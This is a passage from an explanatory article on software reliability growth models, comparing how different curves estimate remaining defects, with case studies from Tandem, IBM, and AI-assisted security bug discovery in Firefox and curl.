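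An engineer can fit the model before testing ends. Wood refitted it every week and looked for when the estimate settled. He concluded from his own releases and earlier publications that this happens about 60 per cent of the way through the test. He thought that after that point the estimated total should change by no more than 10 per cent from one week to the next, and its interval should be shrinking. The table shows part of the record for Release 1.

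| Week | Share of test hours | Found so far | Total, least squares | Remaining, least squares | Total, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 75 | 98 | 23 | 113 |
| 12 | 71% | 86 | 116 | 30 | 134 |
| 14 | 78% | 93 | 129 | 36 | 146 |
| 16 | 86% | 98 | 134 | 36 | 150 |
| 17 | 89% | 99 | 139 | 40 | 142 |
| 18 | 93% | 100 | 138 | 38 | 133 |
| 19 | 96% | 100 | 135 | 35 | 126 |
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 133 | 33 | 122 |

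No weekly change in either total exceeded 10 per cent, so Release 1 met that rule from week 10 onward. But the least-squares total rose by 42 per cent in small steps between weeks 10 and 17. By week 16 the testers had found all 98 defects that the week 10 fit had predicted, and the model now predicted 36 more. The rule detects sudden jumps but can miss a steady drift, so the engineer should also compare the latest estimate with those from a month or more earlier.

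The rule is also looser than it looks, because the ten per cent applies to the total number of defects, while a manager deciding whether to ship cares about the number remaining. Ten per cent of 133 is 13 defects, which is about 40 per cent of the 33 that remained.

The maximum likelihood estimate depends heavily on hours without discoveries. In the last two weeks, testers ran 718 more hours of tests and found nothing, and the estimated number of defects remaining fell from 33 to 22. Under the final fitted curve, the expected number of discoveries in those hours was about 3, and the chance of none was about one in 18. The discovery rate may have been falling faster than an exponential curve allows, or the final tests may have been less demanding.

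The estimates for the other releases stabilised at different times. In Release 2, the least-squares total stayed between 178 and 184 from week 12 until testing ended in week 19, but it proved far too high, so a stable estimate is not necessarily accurate. Release 3 met the 10 per cent rule only in its last two weeks, which Wood attributed to the smaller amount of data. Release 4 met it from week 13 onward with least squares, but its maximum likelihood interval widened from 11 defects in week 12 to 55 in week 19, which should have counted against the estimate by Wood's own standard.

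### Software for the fit

*okamumu/Rsrat* (Okamura, 2024) is a free R package of growth models based on the Poisson process. *Practical software reliability engineering with the Software Failure and Reliability Assessment Tool* (Nagaraju, Shekar and colleagues, 2019) describes SFRAT, a free program that can also run in a web browser. It accepts discovery times, gaps between discoveries, or counts per period. Users can run the Laplace test before fitting the Goel–Okumoto model by maximum likelihood. The developers' site, UMass Dartmouth's *Software Reliability*, also has a related program, C-SFRAT, which can take the type of testing activity into account.

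A spreadsheet is enough for a single fit. Wood used the Solver in Microsoft Excel, which can return a wrong answer if the starting values are too far from the right ones. He recommends starting each week's fit from the previous week's values. For the first fit, the engineer can find starting values by putting the observed counts and the model's predictions in adjacent columns and adjusting a and b by hand until the columns roughly agree.

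## Choosing among the other growth models

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that every defect has the same discovery rate, b, and that this rate stays constant throughout the search. Most other models change one of these two assumptions. Over 200 models have been published, according to Li, Dohi and Okamura's *A Comprehensive Analysis of Proportional Intensity-based Software Reliability Models with Covariates*. Four of them cover the main alternatives, and the choice among these four can affect the estimate more than any choice made in fitting.

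### What each model supposes

| Model | Expected discoveries by time t | Rate at which a remaining defect is found | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | φ, constant and the same for all | A program of fixed content under steady testing |
| Delayed S-shaped | a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)) | b²t/(1 + bt), rising from zero toward b | A search with a slow start |
| Littlewood's Pareto | N(1 − (1 + βt)^(−α)) | αβ/(1 + βt) on average, falling | A mixture of easy and hard defects |
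| Musa–Okumoto logarithmic | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | None, as there is no finite total | A long record in which new defects keep trickling in |

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes the program starts with a whole number of defects, N. Before the i-th discovery, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the average wait for that discovery is 1/(φ(N − i + 1)), where φ is the discovery rate per remaining defect. The average wait is twice as long with 10 defects left as with 20. As with the Goel–Okumoto model, the estimated total can be infinite. Lyu reports that it can also be nearly equal to the number already found, which makes it look as if almost no defects remain.

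In the delayed S-shaped model, defects are hard to find at first and become easier to find as the search continues. The discovery rate per remaining defect reaches half its final value at time 1/b, when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. Wood gives two situations that might cause this slow start. The first tests may only repeat what the developers have already run, or faults in the operating system may block an application's tests. In the second case, the application's test hours accumulate, but the defects found are in the operating system and don't count.

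Littlewood's model, from 1981, drops the supposition that defects are equally easy to find. Each defect has a constant rate of its own, λ, and the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape α and scale β. A defect with rate λ is still undiscovered at time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives (1 + βt)^(−α), and the formula in the table follows. The easy defects go first, so the ones left are harder and harder to find. When α is 1, the team finds half of the defects by time 1/β but needs until 3/β to find three-quarters and 7/β to find seven-eighths. Under the exponential curve, those three milestones would be equally spaced. (Wood prints the formula with the exponent 1 − α and says that α lies between 0 and 1. That must be a slip, because the expected count would then be negative.)

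The Musa–Okumoto model assumes no finite total number of defects. It also assumes that each discovery lowers the discovery rate by the same proportion, so after m discoveries the rate is λ₀e^(−θm), where λ₀ is the initial rate. With θ at 0.01, each discovery lowers the rate by about 1 per cent. The rate never reaches zero, so the curve keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Wood concedes that no program has infinitely many defects, but he thinks the assumption may be effectively true because programmers rewrite the code long before anyone has found them all.

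### Nine models and one record

Wood fitted these curves, except for Jelinski–Moranda, to Tandem's Release 1 by least squares, along with several others. The Gompertz curve, a·b^(c^t), is also S-shaped, and Fujitsu used it at its Numazu works. Yamada designed two models to allow for changes in testing effort. Effort declines from the start in the exponential version but rises first in the Rayleigh version. The table lists the predicted totals in order of the final estimate.

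| Model | Week 10 | Week 14 | Week 17 | Week 20 | Left after week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defects found so far* | 75 | 93 | 99 | 100 | |
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 91 | 99 | 102 | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | 77 | 98 | 107 | 111 | 11 |
| Gompertz | 96 | 107 | 114 | 112 | 12 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 98 | 129 | 139 | 133 | 33 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 140 | 161 | 166 | 160 | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 204 | 220 | 213 | 113 |
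| Pareto | 757 | 735 | 631 | 462 | 362 |

Depending on the growth model, a manager could estimate from the same 100 discoveries that 2 defects remained or that 362 did. Tandem recorded 34 more defects in the year after release, and Wood concluded that the Goel–Okumoto model was significantly better for his data than the others.

Some of the other models look weak even without the later count. In weeks 10 and 14, the delayed S-shaped model predicted fewer total defects than the testers had already found. Least squares allows this because it only fits the curve close to the data points. Wood expected the S-shaped models to predict too few defects because the record bends downward from the start, without the slow beginning of an S-shaped curve.

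The figure of 160 for the Musa–Okumoto model depends partly on a cutoff Wood chose. The model doesn't predict a finite total number of defects, so he calculated when the Goel–Okumoto model would have found 90 per cent of the residual defects and used the Musa–Okumoto count at that time. On the final fit, the cutoff is roughly 25,000 hours. A logarithmic curve that passes through 100 defects at 10,000 hours and 160 at 25,000 reaches about 266 at 100,000. Wood suspected that this procedure explained the model's fairly good results.

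The other two of the nine, the Weibull model and a variant by Hossain and Dahiya, each add a third parameter to the Goel–Okumoto formula. Both gave exactly the Goel–Okumoto results every time. This is plausible for Hossain and Dahiya's variant, because its extra parameter cannot go below zero, and at zero the two models coincide. The Weibull curve, a(1 − e^(−bt^c)), coincides with Goel–Okumoto when c is 1, but c can also be above or below 1. The best value is unlikely to be exactly 1 every week, so perhaps the spreadsheet's solver never changed c from its starting value.

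### Scoring the candidates

By 1983, people were already arguing over which model was best. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983), written for the US Navy, advised engineers to use whichever model suited their data. Several scores now measure how well a model fits the data.

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, measures how well a model fits the past, with a charge for complexity:

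AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the model's maximum likelihood on the record and k is the number of parameters estimated. A lower AIC is better. AIC penalizes extra parameters because adding one nearly always improves the fit, even when it captures only noise.

The delayed S-shaped model can easily be rejected on Release 1, where its AIC is about 32 higher than Goel–Okumoto's when both are fitted to Wood's weekly counts. Both models have two parameters, so the difference comes entirely from their likelihoods. It scales with the number of defects, so it would be about 8 if Tandem's real count was 25 rather than 100.

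Li and colleagues used AIC to compare eleven models on four records from command-and-control projects, each with 38 to 136 defects. They also built versions in which the discovery rate depends on testing effort, measured by figures such as processor hours and the hours people spent identifying failures. These versions had the better AIC on all four records, but on the largest record the best curves with and without the effort figures looked almost alike. Forecasting with such a model also requires forecasting the effort.

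A second kind of score tests forecasts. Li and colleagues fitted each model to the first 50 or 80 per cent of a record and calculated the average squared error of its predictions for the rest. Lyu describes a finer version, the prequential likelihood ratio, in which the engineer refits two models after every discovery and compares their forecasts of the wait for the next one. Suppose both models give the wait an exponential distribution, with a mean of 10 hours under model A and 20 hours under model B, and the next defect is found after 5 hours. The probability density at 5 hours is 0.061 under A and 0.039 under B, a ratio of about 1.6 in favour of A. The engineer multiplies these ratios together over many discoveries, and if the product keeps growing, A is forecasting better.

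This ratio only ranks the models, so even the top-ranked one may still forecast poorly. The u-plot checks a model's forecasts against the actual waits. For each discovery, the engineer calculates the model's forecast probability of a wait no longer than the actual one. With an expected wait of 10 hours and an actual wait of 2, that is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a plot of them in ascending order follows the diagonal. If the forecast waits are consistently too long, too many of the probabilities are small, and the plot rises above the diagonal. The greatest vertical distance between the plot and the diagonal, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, measures how far off the forecasts are.

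### Two curves through the same points

These scores can rule out a curve of the wrong shape, but they are much less useful for choosing between totals. An example is the Goel–Okumoto curve that Wood fitted to Release 1, with a total of 133, compared with a Pareto curve with a total of 462, an α of 0.25 and a β of 0.000177 per hour.

| Test hours | Goel–Okumoto, total 133 | Pareto, total 462 |
|---|---|---|
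| 2,000 | 34 | 34 |
| 4,000 | 59 | 58 |
| 6,000 | 78 | 76 |
| 8,000 | 92 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 104 |
| 20,000 (forecast) | 126 | 146 |

The two curves differ by less than 2 defects throughout the 10,000-hour test. Wood's weekly counts are only about twice as probable under the best-fitting Goel–Okumoto curve as under this Pareto curve, again assuming the rescaled figures are accurate. Goel–Okumoto's AIC is about 3.5 points lower, but 2 of those points are the penalty for the Pareto curve's third parameter. That penalty is a sensible guard against fitting noise, but it is not evidence that the extra 329 defects don't exist.

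Forecasting the wait until the next defect does not separate the curves quickly either. At the end of the test, the Goel–Okumoto curve implies an average wait of about 220 hours and the Pareto curve about 175, but individual waits vary by far more than this roughly 45-hour difference.

Over another 10,000 hours of equivalent use, the first curve predicts about 24 discoveries and the second about 42. The 34 defects found after release are not enough to show which forecast was closer, because we do not know how many test hours a year of customer use was equivalent to. The later count does show that 133 was a good estimate of what Tandem would find within a year.

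In *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, Miller (1991), working with Ariela Sofer, distinguishes how well a model fits the observed data from how well it predicts. A model that does well on one record may also do badly on another. Miller and Sofer conclude that forecasting from a single family of curves cannot be justified.

### Why unequal rates leave the total open

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a NASA report that became a journal article the following year, explains why such different totals can fit. Miller gives every defect its own constant discovery rate, λᵢ, and supposes that the defects come to light independently. The time until someone finds defect i then has an exponential distribution, and the expected number found by time t is the sum

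m(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt)).

The discovery curve is a mixture of many small exponential curves, one for each defect, with a rate that depends on how easy the defect is to find. If all the rates are equal, the mixture is the Jelinski–Moranda model or, when the number of defects is random, the Goel–Okumoto model. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, it is Littlewood's model. The Musa–Okumoto model is a limiting case with infinitely many defects, nearly all of them so hard to find that their rates have a finite sum. The overall rate of discovery can only fall in any such mixture, which excludes the delayed S-shaped model because its rate rises at first.

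Miller justifies the exponential distribution by reasoning that if a defect causes a failure on a small fraction of inputs, and the inputs arrive at random, the waiting time until it causes a failure is close to exponential. The assumption that defects cause failures independently is less certain. In experiments at a NASA laboratory, G. E. Migneault saw programs with two defects fail more often than they would have if the defects had acted separately.

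Nagel's experiments also give direct evidence that rates are unequal. Nagel debugged the same programs repeatedly, restoring the original defects each time. The first experiment used 50 runs per program. A defect that turns up early in most runs has a high rate, and its average discovery time gives an estimate of that rate. From highest to lowest, the rates fell roughly geometrically, each being about the same fraction of the one before. An ordinary project debugs its program only once, so it gets one discovery time for each defect it finds and none for those it misses.

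Now add to Tandem's Release 1 a thousand more defects, each of which testers would find at a rate of one per 100 million hours. In 10,000 hours each has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of coming to light. Together they add

1,000 × 10,000/100,000,000 = 0.1

expected discoveries to the record. The chance that none of them appears is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. The total has gone from 133 to 1,133, and the discovery curve has barely moved. No score or fitting method could detect the difference, because the two programs would nearly always produce the same record. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of the thousand, Tandem would have had to test for about 300,000 hours.

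Such defects hardly matter to a single user. Together they would cause one failure in 100,000 hours, while the defects the model counts were still causing one every few hundred hours. But if a thousand customers run the program around the clock, one of them will meet such a failure about every four days. For some products, even one failure in 100,000 hours is too many. Miller, in *Making statistical inferences about software reliability*, gives the example of flight software for commercial aircraft, whose required reliability is so high that testing can hardly verify it.

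A fitted total therefore gives almost no information about defects that would take far longer than the whole test to find, even if the detector could eventually find them.

### Forecasting without choosing a curve

Sofer and Miller responded by assuming only what all the mixtures have in common, which is that the overall rate of discovery falls, and falls less and less steeply. They find the sequence of rates with these properties that most closely fits the data, then work out its highest and lowest possible continuations.

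In the simplest version, the lowest continuation falls in a straight line at the current slope until it reaches zero, and the highest stays level at the current rate. For example, the maximum likelihood fit in the previous section gives a rate of about 0.0038 defects per hour at the end of Release 1. With that rate and the slope from the same fit, another 10,000 hours of testing would find between 11 and 38 more defects. The Goel–Okumoto forecast is 18. Stricter versions of the method limit how the slope may change, which narrows the range, but their highest continuation can still level off above zero. If it does, there is no upper limit on the total, which is the same difficulty as before.

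Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, take a different approach. They limit how often the program can fail, whatever the individual rates may be. A defect with rate λ survives T hours of use with probability e^(−λT). If it survives, it goes on causing failures at rate λ, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is

λe^(−λT).

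A defect with a high rate contributes little, because the team has almost certainly removed it. A defect with a very low rate has probably survived, but it rarely causes trouble. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and at that value the contribution is 1/(eT). No defect can contribute more on average, so N defects can produce an expected failure rate of at most

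N/(eT).

With N at 133 and T at 10,000 hours, the limit is 133/27,183, or about 0.0049 failures per hour, which is one every 204 hours. The Goel–Okumoto curve with the same total gives 0.0045. The two are close because the program reaches the limit only if every defect has a rate of exactly 1/T, here 0.0001 per hour, and the fitted rate of 0.000147 is close to that.

The more the defects' rates vary, the more pessimistic the limit is. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. They expect it to be at most ten times too high for most realistic software. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, which is the gamma distribution with α = 1, the limit drops to N/(4T). In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they get a tighter limit by assuming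 that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

The limit applies to an average, so an individual program can exceed it. If all 133 defects had the worst rate, about 49 would remain after the test on average, with a standard deviation between 5 and 6. An unlucky program could then fail about 0.006 times an hour. The derivation also assumes, as usual, that use is steady and defects are removed promptly. If diagnosing a defect takes d failures on average, the limit is d times as high.

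*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) uses the limit to calculate a minimum chance of running without failure. For a further time t much shorter than T/N, the minimum is about 1 − Nt/(eT). For Release 1, it is about 95 per cent over the next 10 hours.

The method uses only T and N, the number of defects present at the start of those T hours, and ignores the discovery record. N must therefore be estimated in some other way, such as from the size of the code and the usual number of defects per thousand lines. An engineer who is unsure of N can use the average of the plausible values. In this example, the figure of 133 came from the Goel–Okumoto fit, so the limit still depends on the choice of curve. With the Pareto model's 462, the limit is 0.017 failures per hour, or one every 59 hours. With the thousand nearly invisible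 defects added to the 133, the limit is one every 24 hours, although those defects would hardly change how often the program really fails.

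## How well the estimates have matched later discoveries

Several curves can fit the same discovery record and give very different totals, so a growth model's forecast has to be tested against the defects people find later. Such tests are much rarer than studies of how well the curves fit.

### Tandem's four releases

Wood estimated how many defects remained in each Tandem release at the end of testing, and Tandem then counted the defects found in the first year after release. The table gives his main forecasts, which used least squares, and the numbers of remaining defects implied by his maximum likelihood fits.

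| Release | Found in testing | Predicted remainder, least squares | Predicted remainder, maximum likelihood | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | – | 28 |

Three of the four separate least-squares forecasts came within 3 defects of the later count, but the forecast for Release 2 was 64 and only 8 were found. Wood explains that Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used. There may therefore have been more defects than the 8 they found. On the fitted curve, testers would have found 8 of the 64 in about 1,300 more hours, roughly an eighth of the time they had already spent. If the customers' use was equivalent to about that much testing, the forecast was right. Tandem may also have found many of the remaining defects while testing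 Release 3, which was largely the same code, and counted them under that release.

Wood had some evidence that a year was long enough for the other releases. His first-year counts include problem reports that developers had not yet analysed. When he followed up on some releases, the repeats and false alarms among these reports roughly equalled in number the new defects found after the first year. But the counts leave out any defect that Tandem's own staff found during the next major round of testing. They measure how many defects customers and internal users ran into, which may be fewer than remained.

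Customers tended to find defects in configurations that Tandem could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months. A growth model forecasts what more testing of the same kind would find. The close agreement for Release 1 may therefore be partly luck, with defects that such testing would have missed offsetting others that customers never encountered.

Wood warns that he had to modify the data or the technique for each release, and that no single method seemed to work for all of them. He used the two-stage adjustment for Releases 2 and 3 combined, and added the hours of other test groups for Release 4. He says he was not adjusting the model in hindsight, because the differences between releases were obvious during testing. But he also writes that he examined Release 2 in detail because its forecast had been far too high. That suggests he combined the two releases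 after seeing the error, which makes the combined forecast weaker evidence than the separate ones.

Wood also preferred least squares to maximum likelihood partly because it agreed better with the field results, so those results cannot serve as an independent test of it. With maximum likelihood, the forecast for Release 1 would have been 12 defects too low, and the one for Release 4 more than twice the actual count. He says that every forecast except Release 2's was well within its confidence limits. However, Release 4's total of 51 defects was exactly the lower limit of its maximum likelihood interval, the kind of interval he considered most credible.

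The growth model can be compared with a simpler forecast based on Release 1, in which customers found 34 defects for every 100 found in testing. Applying that ratio to the later releases would have predicted 21 customer-found defects for Release 3, 14 for Release 4 and 62 for Releases 2 and 3 combined. The growth model was slightly less accurate for Release 3, but more accurate for Release 4 and much more accurate for Releases 2 and 3 combined. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few releases at one company.

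### Eight models on fifty datasets

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, ran a much broader test, using 50 datasets. They took 38 from published papers, including those for Tandem's four releases, and collected the other 12 from versions of two open-source Apache projects. Of the 50, 22 came from system testing of closed-source products, 10 from field use of closed-source products, and 18 from open-source projects.

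They fitted eight models to the first two-thirds of the data points in each dataset and extended the curves to the end. One score measured the average deviation between the curve and the actual counts. Another compared the predicted and actual final totals, and a forecast within 10 per cent counted as good. The table shows how often each model both fitted the earlier data closely, with an R² of at least 0.9, and gave a good forecast of the final total. R² is the share of the variation in the counts that the curve accounts for.

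| Model | System testing (22) | Field use (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Weibull | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The inflection S-shaped model adds a parameter to the Goel–Okumoto curve to allow for a slow start. It has the same formula as the Hossain–Dahiya variant, which gave Wood no improvement at Tandem. The Musa–Okumoto model did best on closed-source products, with good forecasts for 17 of 32 datasets. The Gompertz model did best on open-source projects, where Musa–Okumoto gave good forecasts for only 1 of 18 and tended to predict too many defects.

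Ullah and colleagues suggest that open-source users may be slow to react to a new release, which would make the discovery curve S-shaped. They acknowledge that the open-source data do not separate testing from ordinary use, so the two groups may not be comparable. They describe the Gompertz and inflection models as good predictors for all the open-source datasets, but the table shows this for only 8 and 7 of the 18, respectively.

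Even these results somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Like Wood's rule for a stable estimate, the 10 per cent margin applies to the total number of defects, so a forecast can fall within it and still be far from the number remaining. The test also ends with the last discovery in each dataset, so it doesn't count defects that nobody had found by then.

How well a model fit past data was a poor guide to how well it forecast. The Musa–Okumoto model could fit all 50 datasets but forecast only 18 well. Mičko and colleagues' far larger study of 88 open-source projects measured only how well nine models fit past data, so its results are a limited guide to forecasting. The log-logistic model, an S-shaped curve, had the highest average R², at 0.979, compared with 0.976 for the Weibull model, 0.935 for Goel–Okumoto and 0.896 for the delayed S-shaped model.

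Mičko and colleagues warn that a model can fit well and still predict badly. They cite an earlier comparison by Rahmani and colleagues in which the Weibull model had the best fit of three models but the worst forecasts. The Weibull model also came last of the eight that Ullah and colleagues compared. A manager therefore cannot tell from the high R² values in the newer study how many defects remain.

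### Short forecasts and records with no decline

In 2024, Pritchard and colleagues tested their own forecasting method and three standard growth models on two old datasets. Their method fits straight lines to successive short stretches of the record and projects how the lines will change. On the dataset with 104 failures, its forecasts were typically off by about 1 failure, compared with 4 for Goel–Okumoto, one of the standard models. On the dataset with 54 failures, Goel–Okumoto was the most accurate of the four, typically off by 1.6 failures, compared with 2.4 for the new method.

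The forecasts were short, since the settings that Pritchard and colleagues report imply that they held back no more than the last 14 failures in each dataset. The new method's accuracy also depended heavily on its settings. Shortening each stretch from 9 failures to 7 raised its typical error on the larger dataset from about 1 failure to 7. Goel–Okumoto did better on the second dataset, which looked S-shaped, than on the first, which looked roughly exponential, although an engineer choosing a model by eye would have expected the opposite.

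Özkan, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Software Reliability in Softwarized Networks*, tried to forecast the bugs in a new release by combining growth models with information about earlier releases. They applied the approach to two open-source projects, and its accuracy differed between them. Success on one project is therefore weak evidence that the approach will work on another, even when the same people apply it the same way.

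Growth models need the rate of defect discovery to decline, and for some products it doesn't decline before release. In *Predicting Field Defects Based on Software Test Results* (2006), researchers at Bell Labs described a telecommunications system and the operating system OpenBSD that showed no reliability growth at the time of release. They concluded that the standard growth models could not apply and used a different predictor of field defects.

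When developers update software every day or week, the rate of discovery may never decline, because they keep adding defects as well as removing them and there is no fixed total for the discovery curve to approach. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Yim found that simple one-parameter curves did not estimate the outages accurately and turned to general methods for forecasting monthly counts. The best of these predicted a year of outages from one cause with an error below 6 per cent.

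That forecast is useful to a manager planning repairs, but it does not estimate how many defects are left. Yim predicted how often the service would fail, and many outages come from operating mistakes rather than defects. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council report on US defence systems, also recommends looking beyond the discovery record. It favours models that predict quality from measurements such as the complexity of the code, how often programmers change it and how much of it the tests cover.

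### Adams's study of IBM software

Even a correct count of residual defects may be a poor guide to how often a program will fail. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), E. N. Adams of IBM examined whether a company should install every available repair on every customer's machine, or repair a defect only for customers who had run into it. Installing a repair takes work and may introduce a new defect. Its benefit depends on how many failures the old defect would otherwise have caused.

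Adams estimated the benefit of preventive repairs by modelling failures as random events in execution time, with a separate rate for each defect. The rates differed so much that a relatively small number of defects accounted for most of the benefit. These defects caused failures often, so users found them early in the product's life. Once customers had used the code for a combined total of hundreds of months, Adams judged that the typical user would do better to wait for a failure before installing most repairs.

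A correct forecast of how many defects remain may not help a manager decide which to remove, because some defects cause failures far more often than others. Suppose 20 defects remain in a program. One causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average, and each of the other 19 causes one every million hours, for a total of 1.019 failures per 1,000 hours. Removing the 19 rare defects reduces the failure rate by less than 2 per cent. Removing only the frequent one leaves 19 defects, but the program then fails only about once every 53,000 hours.

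Because some defects occur more often than others, a small group of customers will mostly meet the frequent ones, while a large group will gradually reveal the rare ones too. The number found in the field in the first year therefore depends on how much people use the product as well as on how many defects it contains. This supports Wood's explanation for Release 2 but makes his successes harder to interpret.

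Adams's reasoning applies to failures that happen by chance in ordinary use. It is less reassuring about security vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker could use to make a program do something harmful. Attackers search for these defects deliberately, so one that ordinary users would meet once in a thousand years can still matter.

### A new detector in Firefox

Mozilla's use of AI models to search its Firefox browser in 2026 showed how changing the detector affects a discovery record. The developer Simon Willison reproduces Mozilla's monthly counts of security bugs fixed, from all sources and of all severities. The table compares them with a forecast from a Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the 2025 counts.

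| Month | Forecast from 2025 record | Security bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | – | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 20 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 19 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 19 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 19 | 423 |

The curve predicts about 77 fixes in the four months, but Mozilla made 585. Mozilla's engineers had been searching Firefox with advanced AI models since February, according to a Mozilla post that Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. An early scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, led to 271 in Firefox 150.

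Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high severity, so the increase did not come mainly from counting trivial flaws. The other 152 fixes in April were still seven times the 2025 monthly average, though some of these may also have come from AI tools. Willison notes that the bugs Mozilla described included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

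The 2025 record did not support a claim that few vulnerabilities remained. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 a month that year, and the Laplace statistic of about −0.75 does not clearly indicate a decline. The fitted total is about 1,700, with about 1,460 still to find. The 95 per cent interval for the number remaining starts at about 320 and has no upper limit. April's discoveries do not contradict that estimate, because the 2025 record was consistent with almost any number of undiscovered defects.

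The curve underestimated the speed of discovery. In the 2025 fit, the discovery rate per defect is only about 1.4 per cent a month. If 1,460 defects remained, the scan with Mythos Preview alone found nearly a fifth of them. Mozilla could not have foreseen this from the earlier counts, which included only defects that the previous tools and people could find. The new model may have found the same kinds of defect faster, or found kinds that the earlier tools and people could hardly ever catch, and the totals do not show which.

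These counts are a rough discovery record. They show when Mozilla fixed each bug rather than when someone found it, and calendar time is a poor measure of how hard people searched. Programmers also kept changing the browser, so the steady rate in 2025 may partly reflect new defects replacing fixed ones. But none of this plausibly explains a rise from about 20 fixes a month to 423.

### Several detectors on curl

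The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data over networks, is nearly thirty years old. In 2025 an outside researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent its maintainers a long list of possible defects he had found with AI-assisted tools. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, relays a message in which the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the list had already led to 22 fixes. Willison then searched the project's records and counted 49 completed sets of changes that credited the list.

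Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that the curl project began receiving a steady stream of high-quality security reports in about March 2026. Before that, it had received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying people for finding vulnerabilities. The share of reports describing a real defect changed so much that the raw number of reports would have been a badly misleading substitute for the number of confirmed defects.

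Mythos Preview found far fewer vulnerabilities in curl than in Firefox. AISLE, a company whose own AI tool curl uses, reports that a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code yielded only one issue that Stenberg accepted as a vulnerability, of low severity. The maintainers were still reviewing some other bugs from the scan. Stenberg described this result in May. Because Mythos Preview is very good at finding defects, the result could easily have been taken as evidence that curl had almost none left.

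By 12 June, however, the project had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with its next release, up from thirteen a week earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week June 12, 2026*, saw no reason to expect a slowdown. A security engineer had just spent a week examining the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The maintainers had by then confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a separate report from an Anthropic scanner, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all but one of low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs.

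The maintainers still had to check the 45 claims, so we cannot count them as confirmed defects. Even so, the scans' results differed far too much for any single scan to measure how many defects remained in curl. A low yield may mean that few defects remain, or that the model, with the instructions and computing time it was given, was not good at finding them.

A team that adopts a new detector should therefore note the date and start a new discovery curve. The old discoveries still count toward the total, but their timing doesn't show how quickly the new detector finds defects. One scan gives only one point on the new curve, however many defects it finds. Mozilla would need to run several more searches with the same model and comparable effort, on code that had changed little in between, before it could use a falling yield to estimate how many vulnerabilities that model could still find.

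## Measuring defect removal efficiency

Defect removal efficiency is the share of defects that a team's checks caught before release. It equals the number of defects removed before release divided by the sum of that number and the number found in a fixed period afterwards. If a team removed 900 defects before release and customers reported another 100 in the next 90 days, the efficiency is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. The calculation requires only these two counts, whereas a growth model requires a record of when each defect turned up.

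### From IBM's inspections to an industry average

IBM was using a similar ratio in the 1970s to judge formal inspections, in which a small group reads a design or code to look for defects. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan divided the errors an inspection found by all the errors in the product beforehand. Nobody can know that total, so in practice he used the errors found by the inspection and by later testing and use. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a new program found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so Fagan gives the inspections' efficiency as 82 per cent.

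He also used the ratio to estimate how many defects remained. If inspections usually catch half of the errors and one inspection finds 10 in a module, about 10 remain. This method needs only a known efficiency and a single count, not a discovery curve. The estimate depends on the assumption that this inspection was as efficient as the earlier ones. If its efficiency were 40 per cent, the same 10 discoveries would imply that 15 errors remained.

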